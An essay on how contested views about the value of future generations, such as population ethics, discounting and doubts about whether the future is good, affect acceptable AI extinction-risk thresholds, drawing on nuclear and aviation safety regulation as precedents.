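# Should acceptable AI risk thresholds depend on contested views about the value of the future?

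## How a view of the future enters a risk threshold

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how probable a given harm may be before an activity must stop or change. Regulators use such limits for nuclear power, aviation, shipping and rocket launches, usually as a probability per year, per flight hour or per launch. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies committed to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable. The most serious risk under discussion is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

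A limit on plane crashes can rest on a fairly settled account of the harm, which is the deaths of the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and also prevent all later lives. People disagree about whether those missing lives are a loss, whether welfare far in the future should count for less than welfare now, and whether the future would be good. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, name the value of future generations as one of the hard judgments in setting AI risk thresholds, alongside the value of a human life and the right degree of caution under uncertainty. They add that companies already make these judgments implicitly when they decide to develop and release models.

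### What a threshold can limit

Most of the thresholds that AI companies have published are capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can automate a complete operation against reasonably hardened targets. A risk threshold for the same danger might state that the chance of criminals using the model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled, because they limit the harm itself, and capability thresholds as easier to apply, because a company can test what a model does but can only estimate what will follow from it.

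Estimating risk from a capability requires facts about the world outside the model. For each type of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support a number. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the outside factors that determine how likely it is. A capability threshold therefore doesn't include a probability of harm that a view of the future could raise or lower. Whoever set the threshold presumably had some tolerable risk in mind, but did not have to write it down.

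Risk thresholds can also limit either individual risk, the chance that one particular person dies, or societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people at once. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators use the same individual limit of one in a million per year, while limits on an accident with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. A threshold for extinction has to limit societal risk. A one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies would meet the common individual limit, since each person's own risk would be one in a million. The expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year, far fewer than road accidents cause, but that is an average over a great many years without deaths and one in which everyone dies. An individual limit also excludes later generations, because it covers only a living person's chance of dying. Any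 dispute about the future can therefore affect a threshold only through the limit on societal risk.

The number also depends on the unit of exposure. Aviation limits apply per flight hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, whereas releasing an AI model is a single decision. Under a per-decision limit, the total risk depends on how many decisions are made. If the limit is one in 10,000 per release, and the industry makes 100 releases a year, each exactly at the limit, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1% (assuming the risks are independent). It also matters whether a limit applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, which adds up to 90 in a million. The rules now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

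Once a threshold is set, someone has to show that a system meets it. Many industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An AI developer might claim that a model adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic. The developer could support this claim with tests of the model's knowledge of biology, evidence that its safeguards withstand determined misuse, and an estimate of how many people would try to misuse it. This evidence cannot settle whether one in a million is low enough.

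### The break-even risk

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have set risk thresholds in three main ways. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, most copied other industries or countries, and a few, mainly in shipping, systematically weighed costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need the cost-benefit approach because no other industry has comparable potential benefits.

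The simplest version of that approach compares two outcomes. Let p be the probability that going ahead causes a catastrophe, B the gain if it does not, and L the loss if it does, with both measured against not going ahead. Going ahead pays if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p)B > pL

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L). So going ahead pays as long as p stays below

p* = B / (B + L)

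This p* is the break-even risk.

Suppose a technology would save 80 million lives if all went well and kill all eight billion people alive if it did not. The break-even risk is 80 million divided by 8.08 billion, or about 1%. If the loss also includes 100 trillion people who would have lived later, while the gain stays at 80 million lives, the break-even risk falls to about 8 in 10 million. The limit becomes more than 12,000 times stricter without any new information about the technology.

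That result assumes that future generations count in the loss but not in the gain. Suppose instead that the gain is 1% of the loss in both cases, so that it grows from 80 million lives to about a trillion when later generations are included. Then p* is 1/101 either way, just under 1%. More generally, if B = kL, then p* = k/(1 + k), which doesn't depend on the size of the future.

Whether gain and loss scale together depends on what the technology does. A cure that arrives ten years early mostly helps the people who are ill during those ten years, since later generations would have had it anyway. That gain is minute compared with a loss that includes all those generations. The gain would last as long as the loss if the technology left every later generation 1% better off, or if it protected humanity against some other cause of extinction. If going ahead removed a 2% chance of extinction from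 other causes, B would be about 2% of L and the break-even risk would be about 2%, whether the future held a trillion people or a trillion trillion.

The formula can give a regulator too high a threshold for three reasons. First, the alternative to going ahead is often to wait, and then B is only the benefit lost by delaying, which may be much less than the full value of the technology. Second, the formula treats a 1% chance of losing everything as exactly as bad as certainly losing 1% of everything, and a more cautious decision-maker would want a lower limit. Third, the expected net benefit at p* is zero, so a regulator who wants the public to gain on average has to set the threshold below p*.

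### Lives and money in one unit

The example counted both B and L in lives. Real gains are a mixture of lives, health and income, and economists usually add them up in money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to avoid one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

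The $14.2 million value of a statistical life reflects what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. It is not the price of a particular person's life or what someone would pay to escape certain death, and extinction is far outside the range of risks it covers. At that rate, eight billion lives come to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's present output, which no one could pay. The figure also reflects only the choices of people alive now, so an analyst who uses it alone to price extinction gives later generations zero weight, perhaps without noticing.

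### Which lives count

Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist, deals with the missing generations. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, begins from the fact that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will outlive them. How much this difference adds to L depends on the theory of population ethics.

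On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. The loss from extinction therefore includes all the happy lives that would have followed. Counting 100 trillion such lives in that loss brought the break-even risk down to 8 in 10 million. Whether the far future should carry so much weight is a separate and lengthy debate.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who never come into existence cannot be worse off, so L stays at eight billion lives and p* at 1%. Many people who find this view natural also think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. They therefore adopt the procreation asymmetry, which holds that misery counts against creating a new life but happiness does not count in favour. Taken at face value,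 the asymmetry implies that every future generation is bad overall, because each will include some wretched lives and the good ones cannot make up for them. Mogensen argues that the asymmetry does not support that conclusion.

The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare per life. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 50 on some scale, and future people would average 60. Another 100 trillion lives would then raise the all-time average to 59.99, and extinction would prevent that rise. Ten times as many lives would raise it only to 59.999. On this view, the quality of the future matters a good deal, but beyond a certain point its size hardly matters. If future people would instead average 40, their lives would lower the all-time average, and the case against extinction would rest on the harm to people already alive.

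Critical-level views set a bar above zero, and a new life adds only the welfare that exceeds it. With future lives at 60 and the bar at 50, each future life counts for 10 instead of 60. In the break-even formula, the 100 trillion lives then count as about 17 trillion, and p* rises to about 5 in a million. With the bar at 70, each future life counts as minus 10, so on this view a world without those lives is better, even though the people living them would have been happy to be alive.

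Some reasons to regret extinction do not involve adding up welfare. Mogensen mentions philosophers who hold that humanity is worth conserving because it is itself an existing thing of value. On the simplest reading, such a value adds a fixed amount to L. Someone who accepts it and also holds a person-affecting view would want a limit stricter than 1%, but the limit would not keep tightening as estimates of the future population grew.

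### Later welfare and the discount rate

Even someone who counts every future life may not count it in full. Economists mark down future benefits by a yearly discount rate, and the usual guide to that rate is the Ramsey formula:

discount rate = pure time preference + curvature × growth

Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. Growth is the expected yearly rise in consumption per person. Curvature measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, it is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for appraising British government projects, uses 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 for curvature and 2% for growth. The Treasury added 1% for catastrophic risk, bringing the discount rate to 3.5%. The government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, according to the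 University of York (2026), following the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* by the economists Freeman and Groom (2026).

The growth term applies to money because an extra pound benefits a rich descendant less than a poorer ancestor. An extra year of life is not worth less because the person living it is rich, so HM Treasury dropped the growth term for effects on health and discounted them at only 1.5%. When L is a count of lives, two grounds for discounting remain. One is the chance that the later people will not exist anyway because something else has ended humanity first, which is a matter of fact, though it may be hard to estimate. The other is pure time preference, which is a value judgment.

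Even a very small discount rate can greatly change p*. If the 100 trillion future lives are spread evenly over a million years, there are 100 million a year. Without discounting, p* is still 8 in 10 million. With pure time preference of 0.5% a year, a life that begins 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/147 of a life today, and all the future lives together count for 100 million divided by 0.005, or 20 billion present lives. L is then 28 billion and p* is nearly 0.3%, some 3,500 times the undiscounted figure. Doubling the length of the future would not visibly change p*, because more than 99% of the weight falls in the first thousand years.

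Specialists disagree about the half per cent rate for pure time preference. Freeman and Groom recommend keeping it, but they report that good empirical estimates are scarce and that on some accounts of welfare the right value is zero. CETEx, a research group that responded to the review, argued for zero because it found any higher value's preference for present generations hard to justify morally. For projects running beyond 50 years, the Treasury had called for a second calculation without pure time preference, a practice it traced to the Stern Review of climate economics (2006). Freeman and Groom would drop this calculation and show the undiscounted benefits over time instead, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations openly.

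Freeman and Groom found that the Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the obsolescence of projects in unspecified amounts, so it is not a forecast of extinction. A true 1% chance of extinction each year would leave humanity about a 37% chance of lasting the century. They propose to keep the number but justify it as a premium for ordinary economic risk. For horizons beyond about 125 years they recommend no standard rate, and they consider standard discounting a poor tool for irreversible losses such as extinction. Some economists have nonetheless built discounting into models that weigh growth against extinction. Official discount rates were never meant to value the loss of humanity, and a regulator who used one for that purpose would be making a new judgment about future people.

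### Whether the future is good

The strict limits above also assume that the future would be worth having. Derek Parfit, whose work did much to found population ethics, wrote at the end of the last book published in his lifetime that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen comments that "might" falls far short of "will". David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, and indeed no more conscious life. Todd May argues that people torment animals so much, and have so little prospect of stopping, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be morally desirable. Mogensen adds that this treatment of animals may bode ill for digital minds, if people create them and see them mainly as tools.

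To illustrate how such doubts affect the threshold, suppose the future is worth 100 trillion good lives if it goes well and minus 100 trillion if it goes badly. At 60% confidence in a good future, its expected value is 20 trillion lives and p* is about 4 in a million. At 51%, the expected value is 2 trillion and p* is about 4 in 100,000. At exactly 50%, the expected value is zero and p* returns to 1%. At 49%, the expected value is minus 2 trillion lives, which far outweighs the eight billion deaths. L is then negative, so there is no break-even risk, and the calculation favors going ahead however likely extinction is.

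Hardly anyone would let a regulator act on that last result, and most people would reject it without needing a theory of the future, because killing eight billion people is wrong whatever would have come after them. But the same arithmetic produced the limit of 4 in a million. Setting that limit requires knowing that the chance of a good future is nearer 60% than 50%, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show this.

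## Nuclear power stations: limits set against everyday risks

Nuclear regulators had to decide how safe was safe enough decades before anyone asked AI companies to, and they did so without estimating the value of the future. Regulators in Britain and the United States compared the risk from a power station with risks people already faced, such as road accidents and cancer, and wanted the station to add little to those risks.

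### The British limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, and revised it in 1992 after public comment and Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. The figures below come from the revised edition.

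HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. HSE would refuse any risk above an upper limit and would ask for no further spending on risks below a much lower level. Between the two, the operator had to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

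HSE set the upper limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the highest that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks. Members of the public had no choice about their exposure, so HSE set their limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large industrial plant. It treated the factor of ten as fairly obvious and did not calculate it. The public limit happened to match the average person's risk of dying in a road accident.

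Barnes had wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because builders could achieve it. HSE set the "broadly acceptable" level at 1 in a million a year, about the risk of being electrocuted at home, because risks of this size don't worry people or change how they behave. In Britain, then, the duty to spend more on safety ended at 1 in a million, and a station could exceed that level if the operator had done everything reasonably practicable.

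For risks between the two levels, ALARP can require more spending than an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify. Suppose 10,000 people near a station each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from it each year, or one death every ten years on average. A modification that halved the risk for 40 years would prevent two deaths. If society values each death avoided at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to £4 million. Under ALARP, an inspector could still demand the work at £8 million, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

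All these figures measure one person's chance of dying in a year. For accidents, HSE's inspectors calculated the risk to a hypothetical person living in the most dangerous spot. Counting accidents and routine operation, HSE thought most people near a station faced a risk of about 1 in a million, while a handful might face one slightly above 1 in 100,000. The average Briton's risk was far lower.

Newspapers and later summaries easily confuse this with the chance of an accident, as The Independent did in its headline *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*. If a major accident had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and would give a particular neighbor a 1 in 10 chance of fatal cancer, that neighbor's risk would be 1 in a million a year, but the accident itself would be ten times as likely.

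### Accidents that kill many people

A large reactor accident would cause cancers over decades and could make land unusable. HSE wanted to combine all such harms in a single measure of "total detriment", but nobody knew how. It therefore picked a reference accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, and looked for dangers of similar size that Britain already lived with.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used two existing cases to judge what risk of a major disaster society would tolerate. At Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames, safety improvements had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that society would tolerate a risk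 of at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and wanted 1 in 5,000 where possible. It added that people might reasonably demand less risk from nuclear power, because the country could choose to do without it.

These probabilities are for a whole hazard, and a country usually has many reactors. HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely as Canvey Island to kill some hundreds of people, which works out at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year for each reactor. In 1988 HSE had suggested limiting a whole reactor program to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it still believed there must be some maximum number of reactors, but it no longer tried to specify one, because utilities would propose stations one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. HSE limited the risk at each plant instead, so the national total grows with the number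 of plants.

The inspectors also had engineering targets. A "large release" of radioactivity, still far smaller than the one at Chernobyl, was to happen no more than once in 10 million reactor-years, so far as reasonably practicable. A smaller release that could give the most exposed person a dose of 1,000 millisieverts was to happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, and no single chain of faults was to cause such a release more than once in 10 million reactor-years.

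### How a safety case reaches such numbers

No one can run a reactor for 10 million years to see whether it meets the target, so in its safety case the operator has to calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. HSE used its Safety Assessment Principles to judge whether the case was adequate. One of the main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures if the accident requires all of them at once, and add the probabilities if any one failure would be enough.

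HSE gave a simplified example. The pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, but the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failures is

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000 per year

and inspectors would normally ask for nothing more on that branch of the tree.

On another branch, the reactor shuts down but the emergency pump fails to remove the remaining heat. If that pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of an accident is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times too high. If a second, identical pump is added and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, and the total falls to 1 in 100 million a year. But if both pumps depend on one electrical supply that fails once in 10,000 attempts, their failures are not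 independent, and the accident still has a chance of about 1 in a million a year. Inspectors might therefore insist on one electric pump and one driven by steam.

HSE acknowledged that such calculations had limits. For safety software, it would accept no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands, because testers cannot try every combination of inputs. It thought that human error and other factors that are hard to quantify could make a large release up to ten times as likely. It concluded that the chance was "significantly lower than 1 in 100,000" a year, a much weaker claim than the target of 1 in 10 million. It also warned readers not to take a calculated risk of one in a million literally.

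Critics have found large discrepancies between calculations of accident risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. Recalculations reduced the ratio to two. When estimates can change this much, an estimate that is a half or a third of the limit is weak evidence of safety. The calculations are still useful for finding weak points, such as a shared electrical supply.

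### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a first set in 1980, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history published in August 2025. The committee wanted to limit total deaths as well as each person's risk. It based its ceiling for cancer deaths on coal, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed a maximum of 10 deaths for the same amount of nuclear power. It also gave early deaths in one large accident somewhat more weight than the same number spread over many small ones.

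Neither feature survived in the numbers that the Commission adopted in 1986. The comparison with other ways of generating electricity remained only as a goal in words. The two numerical objectives were these:

- For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

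Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these shares into limits of 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer. These limits imply yearly background risks of 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000.

Both objectives concern an average neighbor, whereas HSE's inspectors looked at the most exposed person. Neither objective depends on how many neighbors there are. If the population within ten miles doubled, the expected number of deaths would double, but the plant would meet the objective exactly as well as before. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective was really a limit on individual risk.

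### From deaths to core damage

Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and where people live, so NRC staff wanted targets that described the reactor alone. The 1986 policy proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but left "large" undefined. Staff tried for several years to define it, but found that any definition combined with that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission ended the effort in 1993.

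Core damage was easier to work with. The Commission had left a core-melt target out of the final 1986 policy, but in 1990 it endorsed 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a useful benchmark. Staff combined this with a chance of no more than 1 in 10 that the containment, the structure meant to hold radioactivity in, would then fail. In 1997 they proposed a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release, one that escapes before people nearby can evacuate. This equals the product of the two earlier figures, and it fits the prompt-death objective if such a release would kill about one in 20 people within a mile, since 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 5 in 10 million.

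The same round numbers therefore mean different things in the two countries:

| Figure | What it measures | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of one member of the public because of one industrial plant | British upper limit |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | Death of one member of the public because of a new nuclear station | British benchmark |
| 1 in a million a year | Death of one person from a particular cause | British "broadly acceptable" level |
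| 5 in 10 million a year | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | US health objective |
| 2 in a million a year | Cancer death of an average person within ten miles | US health objective |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core | US benchmark |
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Large release before evacuation | US guideline |

A fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the American benchmark for core damage, would have one core-damage accident a century on average. Most of these accidents would kill few people or none if the containment held. A meltdown figure, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used as a yardstick for AI, is therefore not a limit on mass death.

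The American goals are not conditions for a license either. The law requires "adequate protection", which Congress never defined. In 1990 the Commission judged risk estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Its staff use the goals mainly to judge regulations, to decide whether an improvement is worth requiring, and to assess changes that operators propose.

As of the NRC's 2025 history, the policy statement had not changed since 1986, but the rules around it are changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the agency was instructed to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. A new licensing route, Part 53, followed in March 2026. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher,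 applicants who use it propose their own risk measures and performance objectives. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the measures must be acceptable to the NRC. In July 2026 the agency also proposed to delete "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, from its radiation-protection rules. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the dose limits would stay the same. Operators would then have less reason to keep doses below those limits.

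### The view of the future in the numbers

Both countries' methods start from what living people already put up with. They give no clear answer for a danger that could kill everyone. Like any individual limit, the American prompt-death objective would allow a chance of extinction as high as the limit itself, here 5 in 10 million a year. HSE's treatment of large accidents points to a very different number. An accident that kills 1,000 people and has a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year causes 0.2 deaths a year on average. To keep the same average, an accident that killed eight billion people would need a chance of 1 in 40 billion. These two limits differ by a factor of 20,000, and neither counts anyone not yet born. (Neither regulator suggested extending its figures this way.)

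Regulators have found it hard to include even a familiar long-term harm, the loss of land, in their risk limits. HSE recognized that a very large accident could leave land and buildings unusable, but it defined its reference accident by the number of deaths. In the United States, NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that the safety goals ignored contaminated land, which Chernobyl had shown could be a major loss. Three years later they advised against a numerical goal because they could not predict contamination well enough. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission reconsidered the matter and chose to update its cost-benefit guidance, holding that economic losses did not have the same standing as public health. The NRC therefore counts lost land when it decides whether a safety improvement is worth its cost, but it sets no limit on the chance of losing land.

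A cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by 15 years and a fatal accident by 35, so HSE considered counting the cancer as 15/35, or 0.43, of a fatal accident. It also considered discounting the later death from cancer at 3% a year for 20 years, which gives about 0.55, but found the first method simpler and less open to argument. For harm centuries away, HSE wrote that discounting raised ethical problems and that the nuclear industry's regulators had regarded the resulting policies as inappropriate. The regulators' policy had always been to protect individuals in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today, which matters greatly for the disposal of radioactive waste.

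That policy rules out pure time preference in protecting people's health, but it leaves open whether it would be a loss if those later people never existed. Someone with a person-affecting view and someone with the total view could both accept it, because a power station accident would not end humanity. They would disagree about the limit for a technology that might end humanity, and the nuclear rules could not resolve that disagreement.

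### Is 0.1% only a convention?

Critics of the American goals can fairly say that the evidence does not single out 0.1%. Many in the industry thought 1% more appropriate. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, had proposed an individual limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, well above what the Commission adopted. The Commission thought 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about the risk, but it did not claim that a higher risk would be significant. Tying the limit to other dangers is also odd, because if safer cars and homes halved the rate of accidental death, the limit for a plant would halve too, even though a death from radiation would be no worse than before.

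A regulator can reply that it needs a number people can understand, challenge and change, and that it would still have to choose one whatever it calculated. HSE largely took this view, holding that experts should provide their best estimates, while Parliament and the public should weigh the risks of nuclear power against its benefits. The record gives this reply some support. Barnes's inquiry led HSE to adopt a benchmark for new stations ten times stricter than its general limit. The NRC held two workshops, took public comments and tried out its goals for two years. During this process, it reduced the radius for the cancer objective from 50 miles to ten.

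I find the reply persuasive for nuclear power because people near a plant can argue about the limit and regulators can tighten it after an accident, as they could after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

It carries less weight for extinction, because nobody would be left to revise the limit after a failure, and later generations could not help set it.

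## Civil aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators based their limit on how often airliners were already crashing, whereas nuclear regulators compared theirs with the dangers of ordinary life. They wanted new aircraft designs to crash no more often than existing ones. They calculated from the accident record that any single type of system failure that could destroy an aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

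### From the accident record to one in a billion

Two regulators explain the figure in guidance for manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, gives the history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the group of European regulators that preceded the EU's present agency, EASA, gave more of the reasoning in an older document of the same title.

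The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that failures in aircraft systems, such as controls and electronics, caused 10% of these accidents. The rate of severe accidents caused by systems was therefore

1/1,000,000 × 10% = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

The JAA thought it reasonable that systems in new aircraft should not cause serious accidents more often than that. But nobody could tell whether a design met this target without analyzing every system on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the British regulators found onerous. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total:

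1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The JAA admitted that it assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, every one would pass, but the total risk would be three times the target. The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982 and has kept them. EASA's guidance repeats the same steps, according to a summary by the training company Sassofia (2024). The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA also plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis over congested areas, although air taxis have no accident record from which to derive it.

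Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA sorts them by their worst effects:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may not cope, a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
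| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

In a safety assessment, "several" deaths means two or more. The limit is the same whether a failure would kill two people or 500, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator looked separately at accidents that kill hundreds.

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in all. A failure with a rate of one in a billion flight hours would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time. This roughly fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", which is a failure not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. A hundred different failures, each at that rate, would cause about nine accidents on average. The FAA states that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate, and manufacturers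 are supposed to use them only alongside engineering judgment.

### How engineers use a number they cannot test

Like nuclear engineers, aircraft engineers calculate the chance of very rare events from the rates of commoner failures. One of the FAA's examples combines an active failure, which has an immediate effect, with a hidden one that can go unnoticed until the next inspection. The active failure occurs once in 10 million hours, so its chance on a flight of 2.5 hours is 2.5 in 10 million. The hidden failure occurs four times in a million hours and can persist for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present can reach 4 in 1,000. The chance of both is

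2.5/10,000,000 × 4/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

That is the chance for the whole flight, so the hourly figure is lower. The FAA would still reject the design, because the agency also limits the chance of the hidden failure in such a pair to 1 in 1,000. Inspecting the part every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would satisfy that limit. The limit protects against an aircraft flying for weeks when one more failure would cause a crash.

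Under a stricter design rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. The FAA makes only narrow exceptions. The JAA explained that a record of a part never failing in a certain way "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

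The FAA concedes that component failure data are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. It may therefore accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. But it also expects manufacturers to allow for the uncertainty conservatively, and to build extra caution into the analysis or the design when they cannot check a critical assumption.

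Regulators don't require a failure probability for software. A programming error, if present, causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise, rather than at some average rate like a worn valve. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain after testing. Manufacturers instead follow a controlled process of setting requirements, checking them and testing the code against them, with more rigor when a malfunction would be more dangerous. This gives regulators evidence of careful work, but no failure rate that they could multiply with the others. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors either. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because emergencies vary too much, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

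All this works because even a terrible crash does limited harm. Investigators can examine the wreckage, regulators can ground other aircraft of the same type, and manufacturers can change the design. Airlines also fly enough hours for mistakes in the calculations to show up as accidents. The FAA justifies keeping the Concorde figures on the grounds that safety in service has remained acceptable.

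### The Boeing 737 MAX

A failure's classification determines how strict its limit is, so a misclassification can make the rest of the assessment worthless. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

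Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counteract it within seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Under that classification, the failure was allowed to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the false sensor reading itself, so the test pilots did not face the several alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off.

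Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them, less than two years after the first delivery. Even if all of them had flown day and night for two years, they would have accumulated only about seven million hours. Over that many hours, a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives an expected 0.007 failures, while the maximum rate allowed for a major failure gives 70. Two activations were well within the frequency Boeing's classification allowed, but their consequences were worse than those of a major failure.

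Allowing for a small rate of human error would have changed the result. Suppose a sensor sets off the software once in 100,000 hours and pilots handle it correctly 99 times out of 100. The chance of a crash is then 1/100,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. It also equals the original allowance for all the aircraft's systems combined. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors.

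Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. As that law instructed, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasizes that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. A regulator can then challenge those assumptions more easily, though it still has to judge whether they are right.

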